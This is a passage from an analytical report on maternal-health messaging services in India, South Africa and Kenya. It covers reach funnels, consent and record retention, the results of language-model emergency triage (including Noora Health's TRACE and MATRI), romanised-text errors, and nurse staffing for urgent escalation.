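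Kilkari, which makes weekly recorded calls to families in India, takes phone numbers from government pregnancy registers. *Optimising the reach of mobile health messaging programmes* (Mohan, Bashingwa and colleagues, 2022) reports that Kilkari received 13.6 million records from 13 states in 2018 and rejected about 70% of them, mainly because of invalid dates and duplicate phone numbers. A check for duplicates can exclude the second of two sisters-in-law who share a phone, though the published figures don't show how often this happened. About 80% of new subscribers answered at least one of their first six calls, and 39% of those, or about 31 of every 100 new subscribers, stayed enrolled until the child's first birthday.

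Kilkari's answer rate also depends heavily on the denominator. In its call records, Bashingwa and colleagues found that someone answered only 17% of call attempts but 75% of scheduled messages. The rates differ because the system tried each message up to nine times, so a message answered at once added one attempt to the log and a message that nobody answered added nine.

A call counted as answered if someone stayed on the line for at least a second. Listeners heard half or more of the message in 48% of answered calls, or about 36% of scheduled messages. The 36% may be too high, because Kilkari removed people who had listened to less than a quarter of every call for six weeks. Freeing capacity was a fair reason to remove them, but an operator that drops inactive users should keep them in the denominator.

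### From 10,000 enrolled people to a usable answer

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 enrolled users and follows them for three months. The numbers below are invented, but the 80% in the second row is close to what Kilkari achieved.

| Stage | People | Share of those enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 10,000 | 100% |
| Received at least one message | 8,000 | 80% |
| Opened or heard one | 6,000 | 60% |
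| Asked a question | 2,400 | 24% |
| Received a reply | 2,160 | 22% |
| Received a correct reply | 2,052 | 21% |
| Received it in time, in a language they understand | 1,800 | 18% |

For simplicity, this example assumes that each person asks one question. The operator could truthfully report that 2,052 of 2,160 replies (95%) were correct, but only 75% of the people who asked a question got a usable answer.

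The harm rate has the same weakness. If clinicians find 11 harmful replies, the rate is 0.5% of conversations. But if 5% of questions describe an emergency, about 12 of the 240 people who got no reply were asking about one. Missing replies would then have put about as many people at risk as harmful replies did, and the 0.5% leaves out those 12 people. The rate should be calculated over everyone who asked a question, with each unanswered emergency counted as an incident.

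Nobody knows how many of the 4,000 people who never opened or heard a message would have asked something. They don't belong in a rate of harmful replies, but the operator should publish a count of them next to it, especially if clinics tell women to write to the service when they are worried. The 3,600 who heard a message and asked nothing may just have had no questions.

The cumulative number of users is a poor denominator for a monthly incident rate. Reach Digital Health, a non-profit that helps run MomConnect, has reported reaching 4.7 million users in total, with about 422,000 active in a month. Dividing a month's incidents by the total would give a rate about one-eleventh of that for active users.

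Some failures never appear in the log because a user without airtime or signal can't send her question. The operator can detect some of these failures by placing a few test phones in different districts, on each network, and having local staff send a known question from each phone every day. If no reply comes, staff will know within hours, even when the server shows no error.

### Breaking the figures down

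Suppose half of the 10,000 people have smartphones and half have basic phones.

| | Smartphone | Basic phone |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Asked a question | 1,800 | 600 |
| Got a usable answer | 1,500 | 300 |
| Usable answers per person who asked | 83% | 50% |
| Usable answers per person enrolled | 30% | 6% |

The replies themselves could be 95% correct in both groups, so clinicians who only read transcripts would never find this gap.

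Gaps in real programs can be wider. Kilkari's records covered 21% of pregnancies across the 13 states, but 77% in Delhi and 3% in Bihar. At MomConnect, women who didn't speak English were more likely to drop out because texts stopped reaching them. Operators should therefore compare districts and languages at every stage of the funnel. They should also show the number of people beside each percentage, because in a district where only 12 people asked a question, one lost reply changes the rate by about eight points.

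Retries matter most for poor users. Mohan, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Can health information through mobile phones close the divide in health behaviours*, studied Kilkari subscribers in a trial in the state of Madhya Pradesh. By the fifth call attempt, the system had reached 60% of the richest fifth but only 40% of the poorest. An operator that stopped at five attempts to save money would miss more of the poorest subscribers than the richest.

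Household figures on phone ownership are misleading about differences between women and men. In India, 92.8% of households had a phone but only 47.8% of women had access to one, according to the trial report *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*.

### Shared phones and changed numbers

Asking a woman whether she owns a phone doesn't show who will receive her messages. Scott, Shinde and colleagues (2021), in *Freedom within a cage*, interviewed 29 mothers in rural Madhya Pradesh, along with many of their husbands and relatives. One woman technically owned the family's phone, but her husband kept it all day. Another could use her husband's phone only when he was home, and he answered every call and dialled for her. The researchers chose women who had listened to a moderate or large share of their Kilkari calls, so women in general probably have less access than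 those interviewed.

A better question at enrolment is "Who usually answers this phone, and when do you have it?" The operator can then schedule calls for those hours. It should also let several people register on one number, each with her own record, and have the assistant ask who is writing. Otherwise the assistant may answer one woman's question using another woman's stage of pregnancy.

At MomConnect, the most common recorded reason for a failed text in 2016 was that it had expired, which suggests an inactive number. Users couldn't change the number they had registered. From 2017 the programme saved money by no longer texting anyone whose messages had failed for five weeks in a row, which removed about 129,000 people. But a woman with a new SIM card would have stopped hearing from the service. It would be better to put her on a list for the clinic, so that a nurse can ask for her new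 number at her next visit.

A network may also give the old number to someone else. After a long run of failures, the service should ask a neutral question, such as whether the user still wants messages, before it sends anything about her pregnancy.

Recorded dates can also be outdated. Mohan and colleagues found that only 31% of women who joined Kilkari during pregnancy had their records updated with the child's date of birth. Without that update, women get recorded calls with advice for the wrong week. An assistant that relies on such a record may misjudge bleeding because the record doesn't show that the woman has given birth.

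### Outages, unpaid bills and platform rules

Delivery rates by network help staff tell an outage from a loss of interest. In South Africa they ranged from 71% on Telkom to 82% on MTN. The Kilkari trial left out customers of India's state-owned network because that network had poor coverage in the study districts, so the trial provides little evidence about the people who were hardest to reach. An operator should set an alert for each network and district that triggers, for example, when the share of messages delivered falls to half its usual level for that hour.

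Unpaid bills can also leave messages unanswered. Without a payment method on file, a WhatsApp service that sends 500 replies a day uses up its 1,000 free replies in two days. From the third day until the end of the month, nobody gets an answer. The allowance then resets and the service seems to recover. Meta can change its rates on the first day of any quarter with a month's notice, so someone has to check the budget four times a year. SMS services need a low-credit alert, set early enough for a ministry's finance office to pay before the credit runs out.

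The platform's rules are a larger risk, because they could end the service on that channel. Meta bans general-purpose assistants when AI is the primary function, but not businesses that use AI for tasks such as customer support, according to Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*. A clinic with an automated booking line is clearly safe. A service that exists to answer pregnancy questions with a language model is harder to classify, and the clause quoted by 9to5Mac lets Meta decide some of the definition "in its sole discretion". The countries where Meta has to allow general-purpose assistants are Brazil, Türkiye and several European states, none of them in Africa or South Asia.

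WhatsApp's messaging policy also forbids sending or requesting health information where local regulations require systems with stronger protections. The operator should get a written view from Meta or its reseller on both points. When users enrol, it should also ask for permission to contact them by SMS, because it won't be able to ask over WhatsApp if it loses access.

### Consent and how long to keep records

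Kilkari enrols women automatically from government registers, while health workers in South Africa explained their programme and asked for consent before enrolling women. Mohan and colleagues say that having health workers do this across India might cost too much. Automatic enrolment is easier to defend for recorded advice than for an assistant that stores women's private questions.

WhatsApp requires permission to contact people, as set out in Meta's *Get opt-in for WhatsApp*, but this doesn't establish that they have agreed to let staff read and keep their messages. A first message could say: "We keep your messages 6 months. Staff may read them to check our answers. Reply STOP to leave or DELETE to erase them." In English, that fits in one SMS. People who can't read need a recording. A woman who doesn't want staff to review her messages should still get answers.

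The limits below are a reasonable starting point, though national law may require others.

| Record | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Phone number, in a separate file that links it to a random code | While the person is enrolled, plus six months |
| Delivery log, under the random code | Two years |
| Text and voice recordings | Six months |
| Conversations that are part of an incident | Until the investigation closes |
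| Monthly totals by district, language, phone type and sex | Indefinitely, leaving out groups of fewer than ten |

Keeping message text for six months allows staff to compare a question asked in the fourth month of pregnancy with what happened at the birth. Deleting the text after a few weeks would protect privacy better, but staff would often learn of a bad outcome after the conversation had been deleted.

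### Abuse, HIV and abortion

For some subjects, the log itself can do harm. A helpdesk worker who knows the family, or a police officer with a court order, could learn from it that a woman has HIV or asked about ending a pregnancy. Deleting the message text doesn't remove the danger if the label "HIV" stays next to her code and another file links that code to her phone number.

If the operator keeps no messages, it can't find out whether its assistant is telling abused women to stay quiet, and those women are unlikely to complain. A workable compromise is to let two or three named clinicians read such conversations within 30 days, label each reply as safe or unsafe, and then delete the text and the label. Where the law punishes abortion, even 30 days is too long. The operator should delete those messages as soon as the reply arrives and test the assistant with simulated users instead, accepting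 that this will miss some errors.

Retries need different rules as well. Nine call attempts improve the chance that someone answers, but on a shared phone that person may be the woman's husband, child or mother-in-law. On these subjects the service shouldn't call back unless she has given a safe time, and any text it sends first should reveal nothing about the topic. More of these messages will then go unheard, and the operator should count them separately so that nobody tries to improve the delivery rate by calling again.

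## Detecting emergencies in incoming messages

Operators can use a language model in three ways to decide whether a message describes an emergency. They can give the model a list of danger signs and let it decide alone. They can give it the rules that clinicians follow and still let it decide. Or they can use it only to pick out the symptoms, and have ordinary software apply the clinicians' rules.

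Suppose a pregnant woman writes that it burns when she urinates and that she has had a fever since last night. Burning alone can usually wait, but with a fever it may mean that an infection has reached her kidneys. A list of danger signs might include fever but not the combination, so the model would rely on its general knowledge. In the second design, the prompt states that the two symptoms together are an emergency. In the third, the model returns "burning urination" and "fever", and the software looks up the rule.

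A prototype for MomConnect in South Africa used the first design. In *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*, Zhao and Samey gave a small Gemma model a message and a list of signs such as "Baby moves less". The model returned the closest match, the probability that the message was urgent, and a reason. They trained it on about 12,000 messages written by another model, after discarding those that didn't clearly match their label. The prototype made some of its errors on ambiguous messages, which this training set mostly left out.

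A model that decides alone can also recognise a danger and fail to act on it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a summary of the ChatGPT Health study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, says the tool often named the dangerous findings in its explanation but still reassured the patient. The third design should prevent this, because the model plays no part in the decision after it extracts the symptoms.

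### Noora Health's comparison of the three designs

Noora Health is a non-profit that trains families in Indian hospitals to care for mothers and newborns. After the families go home, it answers more than 50,000 of their questions a month on WhatsApp. Nurses answer every message, and the software only marks the ones that look like emergencies. Noora's first system gave a model a list of danger signs. In June 2026 Noora replaced it with TRACE, which uses the third design. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, published in September 2026, compares all three designs on the same messages.

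TRACE first uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to translate the message into English. The model then checks the message for symptoms using a vocabulary that Noora's clinicians wrote, which links 745 phrasings to 184 standard symptoms. For instance, "fits" and "jhatkay" both mean a seizure. The model also records details such as the stage of pregnancy.

Software then applies 231 rules to identify emergencies. In 141 of them, one symptom is enough. A seizure, for example, is always an emergency. The other 90 also require a second symptom or a fact about the patient. For example, a baby moving less is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first. The rules also vary with the patient's care programme.

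The test used 427 real messages that the developers had set aside, of which 147 were emergencies. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, and the times and costs exclude translation.

| | Danger-sign list, model decides | Clinicians' rules, model decides | Model extracts symptoms, fixed rules decide (TRACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught, of 147 | 83 | 123 | 119 |
| Emergencies missed | 64 | 24 | 28 |
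| False alarms, of 280 other messages | 44 | 87 | 73 |
| Recall | 0.565 | 0.837 | 0.810 |
| Precision | 0.654 | 0.586 | 0.620 |
| Typical time per message | 4.5 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Cost per 1,000 messages | $0.99 | $0.60 | $0.93 |

Giving the model the clinicians' rules produced the gain. Using the same translations, the model caught 40 more emergencies with the rules than without them, but it also raised 43 more false alarms. Moving the decision from the model to software brought no measurable improvement. TRACE caught four fewer emergencies than the model with rules and raised 14 fewer false alarms, and differences that small could be chance. The split design does let staff see which step caused an error.

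The table doesn't show how uncertain the correct answers in this test are. Two Noora clinicians labelled each message independently and agreed on 83%. Their kappa was 0.626, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they disagreed, the senior clinician's label counted as correct. Some of TRACE's 28 misses may therefore be messages on which two competent clinicians would disagree.

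The clinicians labelled the messages using Noora's protocol, and the rules are a written version of that protocol. The test therefore measures how closely each design follows the clinicians' judgment, not whether their threshold for an emergency is right. Another operator should expect a similar gain only if its clinicians write down how they decide what counts as an emergency.

Noora says that it tuned the first system to catch emergencies and that the resulting false alarms became a problem. In the test results in the table, however, that system raised the fewest false alarms and missed the most emergencies. Noora hasn't published how often nurses overrode the old system, so outsiders can't tell whether nurses now see fewer false alarms.

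### Tracing an error to its cause

When the first system made a mistake, staff could only read the model's written reasoning, one message at a time. With TRACE they can check the translation, the symptoms, the patient details and the rule separately. Two errors on messages used during development show how this helps.

A pregnant woman wrote that her blood pressure had gone up to 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but TRACE missed the emergency because the relevant rule covered only women in the programme for high-risk pregnancies, and she was in the one for general health. The clinicians can fix this themselves by extending the rule to all pregnancies.

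The other error was a false alarm. A woman asked what to do in the fifth month of pregnancy if there is swelling on the baby's lungs. The model recorded "breathing difficulty" as her own symptom, which triggered the rule for breathlessness. The rule was sound, so the engineers have to fix this error by stopping the model from extracting symptoms that the patient doesn't have.

The design also can't react to a danger missing from its vocabulary, a weakness that a model deciding for itself may not have. TRACE missed a woman's overdue pregnancy because the vocabulary had no entry for it. An operator could reduce this risk by asking the model to report anything worrying that fits no entry, and sending those messages to a nurse.

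Missing context also causes errors. Fever is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child, so TRACE can misjudge a message about fever if neither the message nor the patient's record gives the child's age. Unlike Noora's nurses, TRACE doesn't ask for the age when it is missing.

TRACE also assesses each message without the conversation before it, which is a problem when the message is very short. *Detecting Urgency in Multilingual Medical SMS in Kenya* (Ngao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied messages from pregnant women and new mothers, almost a third of which had fewer than ten characters. One woman answered "yeah" when a nurse asked whether she still had her headache. The nurses who labelled the data marked her reply as urgent, but on its own it mentions no symptom. When Ngao and colleagues also gave an older type of model the nurse's previous message, recall rose from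 34% to 38% and precision from 46% to 52%. The gain was modest, but the previous message is easy to include.

Noora's clinicians added 48 rules in the first months without help from engineers. According to Noora, they can do this without causing new errors elsewhere or repeating the full evaluation. That is reasonable for a rule that adds a new emergency, since the model's part stays the same. Narrowing a rule is riskier. One planned correction narrows a rule that flagged a woman still bleeding a month after a caesarean, and if the clinicians narrow it too far, TRACE will miss a real haemorrhage. They can check for this with little effort by applying the changed rule to the symptoms stored from last month's messages and reading every message whose result changes.

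TRACE costs about 50% more than putting the rules in the prompt, and Noora calls this an obstacle to growth. But at 50,000 messages a month, the monthly bill would be about $47 instead of $30, excluding translation. A service ten times that size would pay about $165 more a month, which is little if TRACE saves the clinicians and engineers much time.

### What TRACE's live figures can show

By the time Noora published its results, TRACE had sorted 152,421 live messages and flagged 28,535 of them (18.7%). Nurses overrode 17.8% of the flags as false alarms and accepted the rest, about 23,460, as emergencies.

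Estimating the number of missed emergencies from these figures requires assuming that TRACE caught 81% of live emergencies, as it did in the test. The 23,460 would then be 81% of a total of about 28,960, and about 5,500 emergencies would have gone unflagged.

The test result can't be applied directly to live messages. In the test, TRACE flagged 73 of the 280 non-emergencies (about 26%) and a much larger share of the emergencies. At those rates, it would flag at least 26% of live messages even if none were emergencies, but it flagged only 18.7%. The most likely explanation is that the test included more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does. The rules added since launch may also have changed the rate.

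If live emergencies are also easier to recognise, TRACE may catch more than 81% of them and miss fewer than 5,500. A low flag rate could also mean that TRACE misses more emergencies, and the published figures can't rule that out.

The nurses' overrides are weak evidence too. Noora says that nurses work under time pressure and sometimes make mistakes or depart from the protocol when they correct a flag. Leaving a wrong flag in place also takes no effort. In the test, where clinicians labelled messages separately from their daily work, 38% of TRACE's flags were false alarms, about twice the live override rate. The live rate could be lower because the live messages are easier to classify, or because nurses are too busy to correct wrong flags.

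Noora also says that nurses haven't reported more missed emergencies than before, but it gives no number. A nurse who finds an unflagged emergency may handle it correctly but forget to record the miss. To estimate live recall, clinicians would have to label a random sample of the messages that TRACE didn't flag.

### MATRI's same-day cases and late warnings

MATRI combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. To avoid false alarms, its rules ignore a phrase such as "heavy bleeding" if a word such as "no" or "without" appears in the 50 characters before it. This correctly handles "no heavy bleeding", but as described, the rules would also ignore the heavy bleeding in "I have no fever but heavy bleeding".

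If no rule applies, the second component scores the message's similarity to 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. If the highest score is 0.50 or more, the system advises seeking care immediately. If it is from 0.30 up to 0.50, the system advises seeking care that day. However, a lower score may reflect unusual wording rather than a milder symptom, so a woman who describes a haemorrhage in an unexpected way could be told to seek care that day when she needs it immediately.

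Jha and colleagues report that MATRI caught 239 of 270 cases overall, but it caught more of the immediate emergencies (131 of 135, or 97%) than of the same-day cases (108 of 135, or 80%). Same-day cases can also be serious. They include a baby that moves less than usual, which can be the only warning before a stillbirth.

MATRI wrongly recommended same-day care for 14 of the immediate emergencies it caught. If these count as misses, it handled 117 of the 135 correctly, or 87%. Over the whole test, which also included routine questions, it chose the right level of urgency 66% of the time.

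MATRI made 160 of its 263 escalations only after the language model had drafted an answer. Its first layers, the rules and similarity scores, produced the other 103. Even if all 103 were real emergencies, these layers alone would have caught only 38% of the 270 emergencies. MATRI therefore depends heavily on the language model. If the model fails and the operator falls back on the first layers, most emergencies could go unnoticed.

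MATRI's recall and precision are both higher than TRACE's, but the figures aren't directly comparable. MATRI was tested on invented messages, and its figures count same-day cases as emergencies. TRACE was tested on real messages, and its figures count only those that Noora's clinicians thought needed immediate attention in person.

### Indian languages in Latin letters

Many people in South Asia type their own language in Latin letters (romanised text). *Script Gap* tested eight models on 3,153 real WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal-health organisation, in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Of the 860 Hindi messages, 702 were romanised. The models scored up to 24 points lower on romanised text, on a 100-point scale that combines recall and precision across the three labels.

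That score hides what kind of error the models made. The table gives the average for the four best models.

| Correct label | Label the models gave | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Not an emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Too vague to judge | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Not an emergency | Not an emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Not an emergency | Too vague to judge | 12.8% | 25.2% |
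| Not an emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |

The models detected about two-thirds of emergencies in either script, so on average romanised text hardly affected recall. Performance fell mainly on routine messages, which the models classified as too vague twice as often when the text was romanised. False alarms also nearly doubled.

The service can still catch the 19.4% of romanised emergencies among the vague messages if it asks the user a question or passes her message to a nurse. If it treats vague messages as routine, it will miss more than a third of romanised emergencies.

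The cause of the errors differs between languages. In romanised Hindi, the models' explanations suggest that in 73% of the errors they interpreted the message correctly but chose the wrong label, so clear rules should help. In romanised Telugu, they misinterpreted the message in 74% of the errors, and rules can't help when the model has missed the symptom. In one Punjabi example, a woman who is seven months pregnant writes that she can't feel her baby move, and the model treats this as a question about a seven-month-old baby.

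In a simple test, converting every romanised message into its native script before judging it brought two models' overall scores back to about the level for native script. But when GPT-4o converted each message and then reasoned step by step, its recall for romanised emergencies fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. Converting only the messages that the model had first called too vague raised recall to 69.3%, and only 24% of messages needed this second step. Noora translates every message into English first, so it would be worth testing whether TRACE misses emergencies in the same way.

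*Script Gap* also estimates that romanised text could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the partner organisation. The estimate multiplies the 41 million people the organisation has reached since 2014 by the 56% assumed to write in Latin letters and by an average performance loss of 8.6%. In effect it counts one message per person, including people who may never have written, so it is a poor guide to the number of errors in the live service. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so operators should measure the gap again with the model they use.

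These results don't cover Africa, where languages such as Swahili normally use Latin letters and the difficulty comes more from slang and mixed languages. Half the messages that Ngao and colleagues collected in Kenya were in English and 37% were in Swahili. The rest were in Luo, a mixture of languages, or Sheng, an urban slang. A Swahili word can also mean one thing in Nairobi and another in western Kenya, so clinicians from one region may write a vocabulary that fails in another.

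### Weighing missed emergencies against false alarms

A more sensitive system generally catches more emergencies and raises more false alarms. How sensitive the system should be depends mainly on who reads the messages it doesn't flag.

Ngao and colleagues distinguish between two uses of a model that detects emergencies. A filter removes messages so that staff don't have to read them. It has to catch almost every emergency, so they required it to reach 95% recall while removing at least 30% of messages. A sorter puts urgent messages first but leaves staff to read everything. They required it to reach 95% precision while flagging at least 10% of messages, because nurses who see too many false alarms stop trusting the flags. Their models, which predate the current generation, met neither standard.

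TRACE's test recall of 81% would be too low for filtering messages, but Noora uses it to sort them, which is much safer. The researchers' own standard of 95% precision seems stricter than necessary for sorting, since a nurse who finds four emergencies in five flagged messages has good reason to keep checking the flags. Nurses are more likely to lose trust in the flags where false alarms cluster. In Noora's test, about half the flags on messages from women enrolled in care after birth were wrong.

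When nurses read every message, failing to flag an emergency delays their reply. If they reply to flagged messages within 15 minutes and to the rest within six hours, a woman whose message about a haemorrhage isn't flagged could wait six hours, which may be too long to save her. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time and makes other women wait slightly longer. The operator should therefore prefer flagging too many messages to flagging too few, and should also set a maximum waiting time for unflagged messages.

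When a service replies automatically and misses an emergency, staff may never see the message. In *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe the software that PROMPTS began using in June 2022, before its current language model. The software sorted each SMS into one of 58 topics, and experts had given each topic a risk score. If its confidence in the topic was at least 75%, it sent a standard reply and asked whether this had answered the question. The case was closed if the woman replied "Yes". If she wrote anything else or didn't respond, the helpdesk followed up.

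This works well for a question about vaccines. But suppose a woman has a severe headache and blurred vision, which can be signs of dangerously high blood pressure. The software could correctly classify her topic as "headache" with 90% confidence without detecting how serious her symptoms are. If the standard reply reassures her and she answers "Yes", no nurse will read her message, and the records will show a satisfied user. Zhang and colleagues also used the share of "Yes" answers to compare this software with an older version, but that measure doesn't distinguish correct answers from merely reassuring ones.

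If a user's message mentions a possible danger sign, an operator that sends automatic replies should keep the case open, whatever she answers. It can also have two models judge each message and send any disagreement to a nurse. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested this idea on 300 questions from a medical website. When two models agreed that a patient could manage at home, they were usually right, but they were unreliable when they agreed that a case needed urgent review by a clinician. The set contained only 26 emergencies, too few to show that automatic replies are safe. Zhou and Li recommend using the models only to set priorities and choose cases for people to review.

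Requiring agreement between models would also send more romanised messages to staff. In *Script Gap*, the four best models all gave the same label to 67% of messages in native script but to only 57% of romanised ones. The extra messages would add to nurses' work, but at least one model is probably wrong about each of them.

A flag can also trigger an automatic reply. IDinsight's *Using AI to improve maternal health chatbots in South Africa* describes a plan for MomConnect in which a flagged message goes to the front of the queue and the woman automatically receives a text about contacting her nearest medical provider. This gives her some advice even if the helpdesk is slow, but a false alarm can then send her on an unnecessary journey as well as take up a few minutes of a nurse's time.

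Of the two designs that use clinicians' rules, the model with rules caught four more emergencies in testing than TRACE but raised 14 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes a nurse three minutes, finding four more women in danger takes 42 minutes of extra work, which is clearly worthwhile. If the flag sends people to hospital, the extra false alarms lead to 14 needless journeys. That may still be worthwhile, but a family that has made one wasted trip may hesitate before the next. Emergencies are rarer in live traffic, so each extra one found is likely to come with more false alarms.

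The operator can therefore use two thresholds, a low one for moving a message up the nurses' queue and a higher one for telling the woman to travel. Reports of heavy bleeding, fits or a newborn struggling to breathe should trigger both actions at once, even if the message leaves some doubt. For less clear symptoms, a nurse can ask a question first. When no nurse is on duty, the assistant can ask it, and if the woman doesn't answer within a few minutes, the assistant should advise her to seek care.

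## Passing urgent cases to staff and confirming the outcome

Once the system flags a message, someone has to reach the woman, tell her where to go and find out whether a clinician saw her. Take the woman from the earlier example, who is seven months pregnant and bleeding. A service with nurses on duty could handle her case in seven steps:

1. Severity level: the system marks the message as an emergency and at once sends the prewritten text telling her to go to hospital.
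2. Time limit: a clock starts when her message arrives, not when a nurse opens it.
3. Named owner: the software assigns the case to one nurse. If she doesn't accept it within two minutes, the software passes it to another nurse and alerts the shift lead.
4. Contact: the nurse reads the earlier messages, calls the woman, and asks how heavy the bleeding is, who is with her and how she can travel.
5. Referral: the nurse picks a hospital that can treat bleeding in pregnancy, and phones to check that it has staff and blood and to say that a patient is coming.
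6. Confirmation: the nurse calls again to learn whether a clinician examined her.
7. Closure: the nurse records one of four outcomes, which are "treated", "went but got no treatment", "did not go" and "no contact". A case with no contact stays open until the shift lead has reviewed it.

Timing starts when a message arrives because software can also cause delays. In Ghana, PROMPTS's response time once rose from under 2 seconds to 45 seconds over a month. Williams reports that the system kept retrying the records of the roughly 5% of 27,000 mothers there who had no recorded pregnancy status. The usual outage monitors did not detect the problem. A 45-second delay does little harm, but a worse fault of this kind could delay the response to an emergency by hours. Jacaranda now tracks how long data takes to pass between the messaging system, the model and the helpdesk.

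### Time limits, nights and phones that are off

The limits below are illustrative. The clinical lead should adjust them to local travel times and the number of staff.

| Level | Example | First contact by a nurse | When the helpdesk is closed | If she doesn't answer | Check that a clinician saw her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Heavy bleeding, fits, a newborn struggling to breathe | Call within 5 minutes | On-call nurse or ambulance dispatcher, same limit | Call every 5 minutes for half an hour, then try her emergency contact or a community health worker | Within 3 hours |
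| Same day | Baby moving less than usual | Call within 1 hour | Automatic text telling her to seek care now, and a call from the on-call nurse within 1 hour | Call every 30 minutes, then ask a health worker to visit that day | By the next morning |
| Soon | Burning urination without fever | Call or text within 12 hours | First task of the next shift | Try again on each of the next two days | Within 3 days |
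| Question the assistant can't answer | Whether two medicines are safe together | Text within 4 hours | Automatic text that says when a nurse will reply and lists danger signs | Leave the answer as a text | Not needed |

If her phone is off, a text can still help, because the software can prompt the nurse to call again when the delivery receipt arrives.

Staff should contact another person only if the user named that person at enrolment. They should never discuss violence, HIV or abortion with that person unless the user has agreed to it.

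PROMPTS has used automation to handle urgent messages at night. Jacaranda Health's *Faith's Story*, an undated account, describes a woman in Kakamega county who was nine weeks pregnant and bleeding heavily at 9 pm. Within minutes, an automatic reply told her to go to hospital and offered an ambulance. When she accepted, the system sent her details to Rescue.co, an emergency transport company. The ambulance came 20 minutes later, and its crew phoned the hospital on the way. She had a miscarriage, and a helpdesk worker called the next morning to offer counselling. The scheme had linked nearly 900 women to emergency support that year. It needs a dispatcher who is awake and an ambulance nearby, and few ambulances in Kakamega work at night.

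### The PROMPTS helpdesk in Kenya

*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes PROMPTS, which sorts questions by topic and priority, answers about 86% automatically and passes the rest to staff. The paper also reports that trained staff are available at all hours and respond to high-priority cases within a minute. The fieldwork ran from November 2021 to August 2022.

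Accounts differ on whether staff check the automatic replies before they go out. In March 2024, Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, wrote that staff reviewed every suggested reply first. But according to Zhang and colleagues, the software had been sending standard replies by itself since June 2022. Jacaranda's co-executive director, Sathy Rajasekharan, says in an April 2025 interview with Fast Forward (*Sathy Rajasekharan is Transforming Maternal Healthcare With AI*) that staff checked the software's guidance at first, and that Jacaranda automated more of the replies once it was confident that the model did at least as well as a person. Gavi may have been describing the earlier arrangement.

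The 2026 accounts agree. Jacaranda's entry on MIT Solve says the system answers common questions automatically and passes riskier ones to nurses. In September 2026, Jacaranda told NPR that urgent messages bypass the AI and enter a special queue, where a nurse can see the woman's earlier questions and call her. Eighteen nurses cover day and night, and staff audit the quality of answers.

The nurses are also unlikely to check every reply before it is sent, because there are too few of them. If each works five eight-hour shifts a week, the 18 nurses provide about 103 hours of work a day. That allows 25 seconds for each of the 15,000 questions and leaves no time for phone calls. Routine replies are therefore almost certainly sent unchecked at present, and some are audited later.

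Response times are harder to establish. Jacaranda Health's *Helpdesk Stories*, written when the service received up to 3,000 questions a day, promises a conversation with a nurse within an hour. The trial report gives one minute, and Rajasekharan gave five minutes. None of these accounts gives the share of urgent cases that met its limit. "Respond" could mean opening the case, sending a text or speaking to the woman, and a nurse can find out how ill the woman is only by speaking to her. An operator should publish the time to the first conversation for the slowest tenth of emergencies, separately for day and night.

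### How many nurses the work needs

Suppose a service receives 12,000 questions a day, as PROMPTS did in February 2025 according to IDRC, and passes 14% of them to staff. At an assumed six minutes each, those 1,680 cases would take 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, a day. If each nurse works 220 days a year, the service would need about 35 nurses to fill those shifts every day of the year.

PROMPTS runs with about half that number. At six minutes each, its 1,050 urgent messages a day would take 105 hours, slightly more than its 18 nurses can work. Either many cases take less than six minutes or the nurses have very little time for audits. The share passed to staff may also be higher than 14%. Hamilton reports in *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa* (undated, 2025 or later) that about a dozen nurses handled 30% of 10,000 to 12,000 daily questions. They would have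 had little more than a minute for each question.

Even the 21 shifts in the example are too few. They put seven nurses on duty at a time, and seven nurses can handle 70 cases an hour, which is exactly the average number that arrive. Because cases arrive unevenly, the queue would keep growing. If cases arrive at random but at the same average rate all day, a standard call-centre formula gives an average wait of about four minutes with eight nurses on duty and about one minute with nine.

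More false alarms would cause long delays. Suppose half of the 1,680 cases are urgent flags and half of those flags, 420, are false alarms. If the false alarms double, nurses have 2,100 cases a day but time for only 1,680. If they take cases in order of arrival, the wait grows by six hours each day and reaches 18 hours after three days. If they take flagged cases first, emergencies still get a quick call, but half of the 840 questions that the assistant couldn't answer get no reply that day.

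An evening peak causes delays even if the daily total stays the same. Suppose 140 cases an hour arrive between 6 pm and 10 pm, and 56 an hour arrive the rest of the day. By 10 pm, 280 cases are waiting, and someone who writes at that point waits four hours if nurses take cases in order of arrival. The backlog clears at 6 pm the next day, just as the next peak begins. Scheduling 14 nurses in the evening and five or six at other times would remove most of this delay without adding staff hours.

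Confirmation calls also take staff time. If one case in ten ends in a referral and each referral takes six minutes of follow-up, the staffing in the example rises by two shifts a day.

### How ASHABot passed questions to supervisors

ASHABot is a WhatsApp assistant for India's ASHAs, community health workers who receive three to four weeks of initial training. The non-profit Khushi Baby runs it with software from Microsoft Research. The assistant uses GPT-4 to draw answers from government guidelines and training manuals. If it finds no answer there, it replies "I don't know" and sends the question to auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise the ASHAs and have 18 months' training.

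Several supervisors answer separately, and the model uses the most common answer if at least three of them agree. If there are too few replies or a tie, the system contacts more supervisors.

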